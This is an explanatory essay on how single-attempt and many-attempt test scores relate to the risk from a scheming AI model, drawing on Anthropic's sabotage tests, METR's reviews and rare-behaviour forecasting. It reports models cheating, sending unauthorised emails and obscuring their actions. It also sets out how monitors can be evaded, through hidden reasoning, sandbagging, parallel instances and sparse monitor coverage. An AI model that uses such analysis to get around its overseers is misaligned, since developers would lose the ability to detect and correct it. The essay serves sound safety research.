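# Single-attempt test scores and the risk from a scheming AI model that can try many times

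## What a single-attempt score measures and what changes with many attempts

Scheming is an AI model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes it in nearly the same way, as ostensibly following a user's instructions while covertly pursuing a second, misaligned goal. Testers who worry about scheming often measure whether a model could do something forbidden without anyone noticing if it tried. They have the model attempt such a task once or a handful of times and report the share of attempts that succeeded.

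*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions of queries a day. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its own internal sessions with coding agents (models that carry out programming tasks with software tools) over five months. Suppose a model misbehaves in one session out of a million. Even if it copies the conditions of deployment perfectly, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of catching a case, while ten million sessions would contain about ten.

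An instance is one running copy of a model, and a deployment may have thousands at once. An episode is one task or conversation from start to finish, which testers call a run. An attempt is one try at a forbidden act. An episode may contain several attempts, though hopefully most contain none, so ten million episodes are not ten million attempts. An attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability s, is detected and acted on with probability d, or fails unnoticed with probability 1 − s − d. Most of the standard metrics record only success and failure, so they count detected attempts and unnoticed failures together.

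Scores on tests of scheming itself also depend on the scenarios used. *SchemeArena* (2026) varies an agent's goals, the pressure on it and the oversight it faces, in scenarios built to bring scheming out. The paper warns against reading the resulting rates as estimates of how common scheming is in deployment. A 10% rate in such a scenario applies only to that scenario and does not measure how often similar situations arise in deployment.

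### The metrics

The simplest score is the single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, which is the share of attempts that succeed when the tester scores each one alone. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, pass@1 is c/n. A benchmark's pass@1 is the average over its tasks.

The metric pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p, and no attempt affects another, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, though. The tester has only the n recorded runs. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an unbiased way to estimate pass@k from them:

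pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts all the groups of k runs that can be chosen from the n on record, and the numerator counts the groups in which every run failed. Their ratio is the share of groups with no success, so one minus that ratio is the share with at least one success.

Chen and colleagues used this estimator to evaluate Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote short Python functions. They gave it 164 programming problems and drew 200 programs for each. In 2019, Kulal and colleagues had drawn just k programs per problem and checked whether any passed, which is also unbiased but gives noisy results. Chen and colleagues showed that putting the observed rate c/n straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average. Doing so amounts to drawing k runs with replacement, so the same run can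 turn up twice in one group, and the group then holds fewer separate chances of success than k real attempts would.

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a metric for the opposite concern. They were testing customer-service agents, which change orders and flight bookings for (simulated) customers, and a shop has little use for an agent that gets a refund right on one try in eight. Their pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at the same task succeed:

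pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal c/n, and the gap between them widens as k grows. *T1-Bench* (2026), another test of agents, describes pass@k as a measure of whether an agent can succeed at least once under repeated sampling, and pass^k as a measure of its consistency.

Best-of-n means producing n candidates and using only the one judged best. The score is the probability that the chosen candidate succeeds, so it depends on the judge. It equals pass@n with a perfect judge and pass@1 with a random pick. Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one program each. With 100 programs per problem, it solved 77.5% when a judge ran the tests to choose among them, and 44.5% when the choice was the program to which the model itself assigned the highest average probability. The difference between pass@k and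 best-of-n matters somewhat for scheming, because pass@k describes k real attempts, each of which somebody might discover, whereas best-of-n describes a model that weighs n plans and carries out one.

The meaning of a security benchmark score also depends on what counts as a success. In *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026), an agent passes when it resists an attack, so pass^k is the chance that it resists in all k trials. One minus pass^k is then the attacker's pass@k, the chance that the attacker gets through at least once. A model that behaves safely in 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of behaving safely in all of 100 independent attempts.

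### Three successes in ten runs

In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers a model made by Anthropic. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The model reached the end in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With n = 10 and c = 3, the formulas give the following:

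| Metric | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 3/10 | 30% | How often does one run reach the end? |
| pass@2 | 1 − 21/45 | 53% | How often does at least one of two runs reach it? |
| pass@5 | 1 − 21/252 | 92% | How often does at least one of five runs reach it? |
| pass^2 | 3/45 | 7% | How often do two runs both reach it? |

All four figures come from the same ten runs, and none is the "true" success rate at the expense of the others. Someone who will get one try should look at the 30%. An attacker who can start again four times at no cost faces odds of 92%, but if the plan needs two separate intrusions to work, the odds drop to 7%. (The shortcut formula would have put pass@2 at 51% and pass@5 at 83%.)

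Ten runs give only a rough estimate, however. The estimator can't go beyond k = 10, and it returns 100% from k = 8 upward because only seven runs failed, so any eight must include a success. The 100% doesn't mean success is certain. A single run can also change the results considerably. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the same simulation in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported 3 of 10. The extra success raises pass@5 from 78% to 92%. The May post also reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, so the 30% describes one version of the model at one time.

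AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so nothing in the test was covert. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off security alerts. The seven failures therefore had no consequences for the model, and we can't estimate d from them. The same model might also have a lower s in a defended network, and AISI says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

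### Why more attempts change the quantity

The 30% and 92% scores measure different quantities, rather than one quantity with different precision. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a paper on red teaming, in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. They borrow a distinction from statistics between an estimate, the number a study produces, and an estimand, the real-world quantity the study tries to estimate. Recording more runs makes the estimate more precise if the definition of success stays fixed. But if a task counts as a success whenever any of k attempts works, increasing k changes the estimand. They compare this to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new treatment against three-year survival on the old one, a comparison that would be invalid however many patients took part.

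One published comparison covers two techniques for jailbreaking, that is, for getting a chat model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse. The newer technique scored 0.89 and the older one 0.31 on the same model, Llama 2 13B Chat. But the 0.31 was based on a single response to each request, and the 0.89 on the best of 392. If each response has just a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. So we can't tell from the two scores alone whether the gap reflects a better technique or 391 extra tries.

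To measure the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues reran the newer technique's experiment on two Llama 2 models, with 49 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 in all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose as sampling became more random. This was because more requests had moved from practically no chance of success to a small one, which adds up over 49 tries. In a further experiment, they repeated 160 unmodified requests 50 times each and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised techniques in an earlier study had scored 88%, also with around 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that plain repetition can account for much of a high score.

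Two models with the same single-attempt score can perform very differently over many attempts, depending on how their chances of success are spread across tasks. If one model has a 10% chance per attempt on each of 100 tasks, and another always succeeds on ten of the tasks and never on the other ninety, both have a pass@1 of 10%. Over 50 independent attempts per task, the first model's pass@50 is 99.5% and the second's is still 10%. Jones and colleagues call the quantity that varies here the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one given input makes the model show a given behaviour. An average over inputs hides how much this probability differs between them.

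Current models show the same effect. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four of them on 25 simulated banking tasks that involved a back-and-forth with an employee, with eight attempts per task. The figures below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 72% | 8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |
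| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |

Gemini and Grok tie on single attempts, yet Grok managed 22 of the 25 tasks at least once and none of them every time. GPT-6.1 Sol comes last on pass@8 and first on pass^8. If every attempt at every task had an independent 42.5% chance of success, matching its single-attempt score, its pass@8 would be 99%. It was 56%, because the model failed eleven tasks on all eight tries. The same assumption underestimates pass^8. In the retail half of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%, where 0.61 to the eighth power would have been 2%. An average single-attempt score therefore can't be converted into a many-attempt score without knowing how the chance of success varies across tasks. Rupawalla adds that even a properly computed pass^k predicts the results of k fresh attempts only if the attempts are independent and identically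 distributed. The same condition applies to pass@k.

### Three views of the risk

There are three views on how to use a test score to estimate the risk from a scheming model. The first is that the single-attempt score is the right figure, because a failed attempt can expose the model and prevent later ones. The second is that risk adds up over attempts, so the right figure is the aggregate risk, the probability that a behaviour occurs at least once over a whole deployment. The third is that any measured rate is suspect, because a scheming model chooses when to act and may hold back when it suspects a test.

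The views differ mostly on questions of fact. One is whether anyone notices a failed attempt and acts on it. Another is whether repeated attempts are independent, or whether a model that fails a task once tends to fail it every time, as GPT-6.1 Sol did on eleven of Rupawalla's tasks. The views also differ on whether one instance can learn from another's failure, and whether a model behaves in a test as it would in deployment. *SchemeArena* acknowledges that it cannot fully rule out that a model recognises an evaluation. A further question is how much a few hundred runs that find nothing can tell us about something that might happen once in a million.

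## The view that one attempt is the right unit because failure exposes the model

A model that tries something forbidden and fails may not get to try again, because developers who notice the failure can withdraw the model, retrain it or watch it more closely. Since every instance runs the same model, one instance's failure can take away the other instances' opportunities too. A scheming model with a thousand instances has a thousand chances to be caught, and it makes little sense to count successes that could only have happened after the first detected failure.

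Anthropic relies on this argument in its risk reports for Claude models. It starts from a single-attempt score and concludes that it would very probably catch a model with a hidden goal, though it doesn't present this as a choice between pass@1 and pass@k.

### The side-task test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. One risk it covers is sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Some of the evidence that Opus 4.6 couldn't do this without being caught comes from a test called SHADE-Arena. Each task pairs a long piece of ordinary work with a harmful side task. The tester explicitly tells the model to do both without looking suspicious to a monitor, a second model that reads what the first one did. A run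 counts as a success only if the model finishes the side task and the monitor doesn't flag it.

Opus 4.6 succeeded in 18% of runs when it could reason in writing before acting and the monitor could read that reasoning, and in 16% when it had to act without written reasoning. Anthropic concluded that a model with similar skill and a genuine hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

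Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and behaviour, describes the test set-up in more detail. The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model. Anthropic designed it to resemble a monitor previously used on internal sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and kept the same threshold for triggering a review. By February the company's own monitors ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic considers more effective. A real attempt inside the company would therefore have faced a better monitor than the one in the test, if it happened where a monitor was running.

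Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at keeping the secret task out of its reasoning. According to Anthropic, it mentioned the task 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Without written reasoning, however, it did worse than its predecessors, scoring 16% against 26% for Opus 4.5 and 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since Opus 4.6 hadn't beaten the older models' best score in the two main settings, Anthropic concluded that the risk of successful sabotage had not gone up. In a less realistic setting, where the model could plan on a scratchpad hidden from the monitor, it succeeded 46% of the time. Anthropic treats this as a rough upper bound on what the model could do in this test.

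Anthropic says the test does not provide strong evidence. Nobody has measured how well humans do at the same tasks, and there is no agreed score at which to start worrying. The testers tried several prompts to bring out the model's best performance but did not fine-tune it (train it further) on the side tasks, so it might have done better in other circumstances. A model also graded the runs, and staff read only a handful of the transcripts. Anthropic ran another test of deliberately rare misbehaviour but had no confidence in its results.

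Anthropic's account also doesn't give the number of tasks or runs behind the 18%. The 95% confidence interval would be about 12% to 27% with 100 runs, and about 16% to 21% with 1,000. The account doesn't separate failures where the model never finished the side task from those where the monitor flagged the attempt. This second omission matters more for the argument about exposure, because an unfinished side task that nobody notices doesn't expose the model.

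### From a low score to getting caught

An 18% success rate means an 82% failure rate, which is high but not overwhelming. The conclusion makes more sense if a model with a real goal has to act more than once and succeed every time, because repetition then lowers its chances. If each attempt has an independent 18% chance of success, two attempts both succeed 3% of the time and three all succeed 0.6% of the time. The relevant score is then pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, as it is for a customer-service agent that has to get every refund right.

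This argument works only if a detected failure has consequences. Anthropic expects that detecting a few unambiguous attempts could lead it to remove Opus 4.6 from key deployments, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. To carry out any difficult sabotage, the model would therefore have to avoid easily detected errors, avoid writing its plans where a monitor could read them, and judge correctly how closely anyone was watching in each setting.

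This view relies heavily on the word "unambiguous". Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had seen it send unauthorised emails in rare instances and acquire authentication tokens aggressively. Anthropic attributed these incidents to over-eagerness to finish the assigned task, changed Claude Code to reduce some of the behaviour, and released the model. That explanation may well be right, but a failed attempt by a scheming model could look much the same. It would then not count towards d, because people would have noticed it without acting on it as a scheming attempt.

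Another of Anthropic's reasons to expect exposure is that the model is unreliable. In internal testing, Opus 4.6 occasionally got dates wrong, ignored tools it had available and deleted files by accident, often in the settings where Anthropic had worked hardest on its performance. A model that makes such mistakes would probably also make some while hiding a goal, which it would have to do across a large number of monitored interactions. This evidence is indirect, as Anthropic says, because deleting the wrong file and revealing a secret are different kinds of mistake, and a model prone to the first could still avoid the second.

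Experience with earlier models also supports this view. Customers and staff had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for high-stakes work, and Anthropic believes it would have seen warning signs if that model had been consistently pursuing hidden goals. It saw none, and it considers Opus 4.6 similar enough in training and ability for this evidence to apply to it too. Anthropic adds that the argument can't be used for every future model, because it requires a recent predecessor that is not dramatically less capable and showed no such signs. It also accepts that a model might decide any risk of detection is too great and do nothing for months, though Anthropic thinks this very unlikely without intermediate failures.

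The absence of detected attempts is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed an attempt. If each attempt had a 0.8% chance of detection, a model could make 100 attempts and still have a 45% chance that none were detected.

Anthropic has tested its auditors by training or instructing models to misbehave and then asking the auditors to find the problem. In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone identified the odd behaviour in 7 of 10 cases. One of its three misses was a model that passively did poor research, which an observer could mistake for ordinary weakness. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. However, Anthropic had not explicitly trained the three models to conceal the sabotage.

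### The chance of success before detection

Suppose a scheming model keeps trying until it either succeeds once or someone catches it. With s and d as before, each attempt fails unnoticed with probability 1 − s − d, and the model then tries again.

To succeed on attempt number i, the model must first fail unnoticed i − 1 times and then succeed, which has probability (1 − s − d)^(i − 1) × s. Adding this up over the first k attempts gives a geometric series, with the sum

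P(success before detection, within k attempts) = s/(s + d) × [1 − (1 − s − d)^k]

As k grows, the part in square brackets approaches 1, which leaves s/(s + d). This limit depends on how likely success is compared with detection. Unnoticed failures don't affect it because they only postpone the result.

If the plan needs three successes, the model must succeed three times before it is detected. The long-run probability of this is the cube of s/(s + d) if the odds stay the same after each success. The table gives the results for s = 0.18.

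| Failures that someone detects and acts on | d | One success within 5 attempts | One success, unlimited attempts | Three successes, unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.82 | 18% | 18% | 0.6% |
| One in five | 0.164 | 46% | 52% | 14% |
| One in a hundred | 0.0082 | 62% | 96% | 87% |

If every failure leads to detection, the model never gets another attempt after failing, so its single-attempt score equals its long-run risk. If only one failure in a hundred leads to detection, a score of 18% understates that risk by a factor of about five. A model with a lower score can also pose a higher risk. One that succeeds on 1% of attempts (s = 1%) and is detected after 0.1% of failures (d = 0.1%) has a 91% chance of succeeding before anyone stops it, compared with 18% for a model that scores 18% and is detected after every failure.

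The hidden-scratchpad result allows a rough guess at where Opus 4.6 belongs in the table, at least for the test itself. With the scratchpad, the model finished the side task unflagged in 46% of runs, so it must have finished it in at least 46%. If it finished just as often when the monitor could read its reasoning, the monitor must have flagged a finished side task in at least 28% of those runs, since only 18% were successes. With d at 0.28 or more, the chance of succeeding before detection is at most 39%, and the chance of three successes before detection is at most 6%. The guess could easily be off, because planning in private may itself help the model finish, but it suggests that the monitor caught a good share of the failures.

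The monitor in the test reviews every run, but detection in a real deployment could be much weaker. In February 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitor covered at least 10% of prompts from most Claude Code users inside the company, and it read them after the fact. Thinner coverage lowers d and raises s, because some side tasks that the test's monitor would have flagged now succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor flagged all 82 failures in every 100 runs and that the model had finished the side task in half of them. If a monitor of the same quality read one run in ten and there were no other checks, s would rise from 18% to 55%, d would fall from 82% to 8%, and the chance of success before detection would be 87%.

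Staff also report odd behaviour, a person must review code before it enters a shared codebase, and limits on outgoing data make it harder for a model to copy its weights (the numbers that make up the model) out. A long session contains many prompts, so a monitor that samples prompts has several chances to pick one from it. For outside customers, however, Anthropic had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on users and researchers to report problems voluntarily.

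### Success, detection and reversal

A model can succeed before it gets caught. In the bottom row of the table, if the model carries on after its successes, there is a 98% chance that someone detects it within 500 attempts and a 96% chance that it succeeds at least once before it is detected. Anthropic's claim that it would very probably catch the model can therefore be true even when the model very probably succeeds first.

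How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the damage. Anthropic argues that people could reverse most of the harm from targeted sabotage of safety research if they caught it reasonably quickly. It also expects that catching even a low percentage of attempts would be enough, because it would then search for the others and repair the damage. It thinks most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible. If this is right, s/(s + d) overstates the danger, since a success would count only if it stayed hidden long enough. This argument applies fairly well to a tampered experiment, but less well to a copy of a model on somebody else's computers, because people could discover the copy and still be unable to recover it.

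The formula also assumes that attempts come one at a time and that the response to a detection is immediate. If ten instances each make an independent attempt at once, detecting one doesn't stop the other nine. The chance of at least one success is then pass@10, or 86% for s = 0.18, even if the monitor flags every failure a minute later. Anthropic answers that instances can pass plans to one another only through plain-text channels that monitors or employees read, and it expects that a person would probably come across any large piece of unusual information that spread to hundreds of them. That is a reasonable answer for a complicated joint plan, but instances that all had the same goal from training wouldn't need to exchange messages to act on it in the same week.

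Different kinds of sabotage need different numbers of successes, and Anthropic sorts eight routes to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult each act would be. Planting a hidden weakness in code takes few acts, but they are difficult. SHADE-Arena's side tasks may be easier than that, in which case 18% is too high for s. Sandbagging, which here means deliberately doing poor work on safety research, is at the other extreme, because each act is easy but the model would need a great many of them. If it needed ten successes and someone detected one failure in five, its chance of succeeding would be below 0.2%. If someone detected only one failure in a hundred, its chance would be 64%.

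Sandbagging is still a problem for the exposure argument, because deliberately bad work looks like an honest mistake, so d may be close to zero for each act. Anthropic rates monitoring as only a weak protection against it and relies mainly on evidence that the model is not inclined to sandbag. Anthropic also says that its argument about a few acute acts of sabotage does not directly address diffuse, simple ones.

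### METR's reviews

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, has twice reviewed Anthropic's case with access to unpublished material. Both times it agreed that the overall risk was very low but had doubts about inferring from test results that a model couldn't hide.

The earlier review concerned a pilot report in which Anthropic (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of this kind. One supporting claim was that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers mostly agreed but objected that hiding a goal might not be a complex task. A model could learn in training not to mention certain things, without ever working out in writing that it should keep them secret. A monitor that reads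 the reasoning would then find nothing. METR thought this was more likely if training had penalised unwanted reasoning. Anthropic first told METR that such pressure was negligible, but when METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that it may not have been.

METR also questioned how reassuring unreliability is. It thought a set-up such as a vote over 1,000 samples might get Opus 4 to do hour-long software tasks reliably. Repeating the work and choosing well can sometimes turn an unreliable model into a reliable system, as with the best-of-n scores for Codex. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 a sabotage risk, because such a set-up would be costly and impractical, and hour-long tasks fell well short of what sabotage would need.

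METR was not surprised that auditors caught the misbehaviour planted in the exercises, because it was broad and easy to trigger. METR wanted to know whether the auditors would catch something subtle or rare.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Opus 4.6. METR gave a verdict of "Uncertain" on the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. It thought the model could probably recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial. It had also found low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could manage, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against 5 for Opus 4.5, although it had used different infrastructure and checks for the two models.

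The review gives reasons to think the 18% may be too high or too low. Anthropic told METR privately that its side-task experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about this ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. METR also expected that more training could bring out higher scores, including in the hidden-scratchpad setting that Anthropic had used as its rough upper bound. METR's own preliminary results indicated that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring competently with its reasoning turned off. METR had not yet tested Opus 4.6 but thought it could probably do the same. This is in some tension with the fall from 26% to 16% in Anthropic's test, though the two organisations used different tests.

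METR also disputed the argument from earlier models. It judged, from its own measurements and what Anthropic had told it about the changes in training, that Opus 4.6 might differ too much from Opus 4.5 for the older model's good behaviour to give strong assurance. It also worried that the monitors, which are Claude models, might respond to the same signal that triggers misbehaviour in the model they watch, which would lower d for many attempts at once. One of its recommendations was to raise the coverage of Claude Code monitoring from 10% to close to 100%, which would raise d and lower s in the model above.

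METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its overall agreement if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. So its conclusion also depends partly on the expectation that serious misbehaviour would have come to light. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication of the review. METR said the company's check led to only one change, the rewording of a minor point.

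### The argument after Opus 4.6

Anthropic was still making the argument in April, but was less confident in parts of it. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, the model AISI had tested on simulated network attacks. The update separates the probability that the model attempts something harmful from the probability that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Tests of covert abilities count as evidence on both, because a model that hides badly would show its intentions during testing and fail to get past the monitors later.

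In the update, Anthropic maintained that its models up to Opus 4.6 could not hide coherent misaligned goals "reliably across high volume usage". This is the clearest form of the exposure argument, in which a larger deployment strengthens the developer's case. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave less weight to experience with earlier models, because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It still judged that the new model's ability to deceive was too limited to invalidate Anthropic's evidence. However, it had seen earlier versions of Mythos Preview actively obscure what they were doing in rare cases, and it had found errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

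The side-task test had also changed by then. *SHADE-Arena*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview results, describes a monitor based on Opus 4.6 that could reason before judging, in place of Sonnet 4. A stronger monitor can lower s and raise d even if the model under test hasn't changed, so a score from the new version isn't comparable with the 18%.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 again compared the new model with an earlier one. Anthropic had assessed Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as posing very low alignment risk. It reported that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. The card's summary also covered the model's observed covert capabilities, so these were still part of the assessment.

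The following month, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its second Risk Report, which covered February to July, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company's report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automatic filter used to defend against chemical and biological misuse. The filter is meant for a different danger, but Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and any value of d assumes that the monitors are working.

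## The view that risk must be added up over the whole deployment

If nobody notices a failed attempt, the model can try again in the next episode, so its chance of succeeding at least once grows with the number of episodes. Suppose a model attempts sabotage in one episode out of a million, and 18% of its attempts succeed unnoticed, as in Anthropic's side-task test. Over ten million episodes it would make about ten attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.18/1,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 83%. If it attempted sabotage only once in a billion episodes, the chance would be about 0.2%.

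The single-attempt score is 18% in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine how risky the deployment is. On this view, a tester has to estimate how likely the behaviour is on each input the deployed model will receive, including rare ones, and then add up the chances. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to do this from a small test. They wrote mainly about users who try to misuse a model, and ran a separate set of experiments on misaligned actions. They thought the scale of deployment mattered most for high-stakes risks, where one failure could be catastrophic.

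### Three measures of a deployment's risk

The method starts with a single input, which Jones and colleagues call a query. A tester gives the model this input many times, and the share of outputs that show the behaviour estimates the input's elicitation probability, p. The tester needs many outputs to tell an input that produces the behaviour once in 200 tries from one that practically never does. Jones and colleagues found that many inputs have a p above zero but below 1%, including some that the model nearly always refuses.

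A deployment with n inputs has n such probabilities, p_1 to p_n. The worst-query risk is the highest of them. The behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold, so it counts only inputs that bring out the behaviour fairly regularly. The aggregate risk is the probability that the behaviour occurs at least once if the model answers each input once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

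Each bracket is the chance that one input passes without incident, and the product is the chance that all of them do.

In a deployment of 1,000 inputs, one might have a p of 20%, nine a p of 1%, and the other 990 a p of 0.01%. The worst-query risk is then 20%. With a threshold of 10%, the behaviour frequency is one in 1,000. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.99^9 × 0.9999^990, or about 34%. A single-attempt score would estimate the average p, which is only 0.04%.

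If the developer finds the worst input and fixes it, the worst-query risk falls to 1% and the behaviour frequency to zero, but the aggregate risk is still 17%. If instead the deployment grows to 10,000 inputs in the original proportions, the aggregate risk rises to 98% while the other two measures stay the same. Jones and colleagues found in their own data that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single input had a high p.

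The right measure of risk from a scheming model depends on the kind of harm. Aggregate risk suits an act that has to succeed only once, such as copying the model's weights to an outside computer. Sandbagging takes many acts, so how often it occurs matters more than whether it ever does.

What the aggregate risk means also depends on what p measures. If p is the chance that the model makes an attempt, the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one attempt, including attempts that fail and expose the model. For it to be the chance of at least one unnoticed success, p must be the chance that the model makes an attempt and succeeds unnoticed. Even then, the formula doesn't account for a developer preventing further attempts by withdrawing the model after the first detection.

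### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

A test of 1,000 inputs will probably contain no input as dangerous as the worst of 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate how dangerous that input would be from the pattern among the worst inputs in the test. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Estimate p for each of the m inputs in the test.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, and it spreads out the very small probabilities. A p of one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one half becomes 0.37.
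3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate for each the share S of all inputs that would score higher. In a test of 1,000 inputs, S is about one in 1,000 for the highest score and one in 100 for the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to the ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
5. For a deployment of n inputs, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert the score back into a probability.

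Suppose that, on the fitted line, p is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the one-in-100 input and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the one-in-1,000 input. The size of the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor each time the inputs become ten times rarer.

| How rare the input is | Its elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
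| One in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| One in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| One in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| One in a million | 6.5% | Forecast |

The forecast worst-query risk in a deployment of 100,000 inputs is therefore 1.7%. The same line gives the behaviour frequency, since about one input in 100,000 has a p above 1.7%. Jones and colleagues forecast the aggregate risk by simulating a deployment. They give each simulated input a random rank. If the rank is common enough to appear in the test results, they look up its p there, and if it is rarer, they read its p from the line. They then put all the values into the product formula.

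Small errors in the test grow as the forecast extends further beyond it. If the line had put the one-in-1,000 input at about one in 32,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the one-in-100,000 input would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%, so a threefold error would become a nearly sixfold one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts from only ten scores are sensitive to which inputs happened to be in the test.

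Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random draws tends towards one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the draws came from. For one of these, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to this type, by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the model's error is roughly linear in the logarithm of the computing power used. Drawing more inputs and keeping the worst is also a kind of optimisation, so they thought it might follow a similar law. These are reasons to try a line, but whether it holds for a given behaviour has to be tested.

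### Forecasts of misuse

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two base models Anthropic had trained them from would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 inputs for each substance. The researchers split these at random into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 inputs and large sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployments, so they could compare each forecast from a small set with the actual result in a large one.

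Most of these experiments calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly one fixed sentence containing a piece of harmful information. This takes a single pass through the model, whereas sampling each input many times would have taken too much compute. However, a model can give the same information in many other words, and the calculation leaves those answers out. The experiments therefore test the extrapolation well, but the probabilities are not realistic estimates of how often the model would help.

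As a baseline, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in the test, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −log p. It extrapolates from the average input, whereas the line uses only the ten worst inputs. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, with the equivalent factor in brackets.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
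|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (50 times) | 2.4 (250 times) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 (6 times) | 3.7 (4,500 times) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (20 times) | 2.5 (330 times) |

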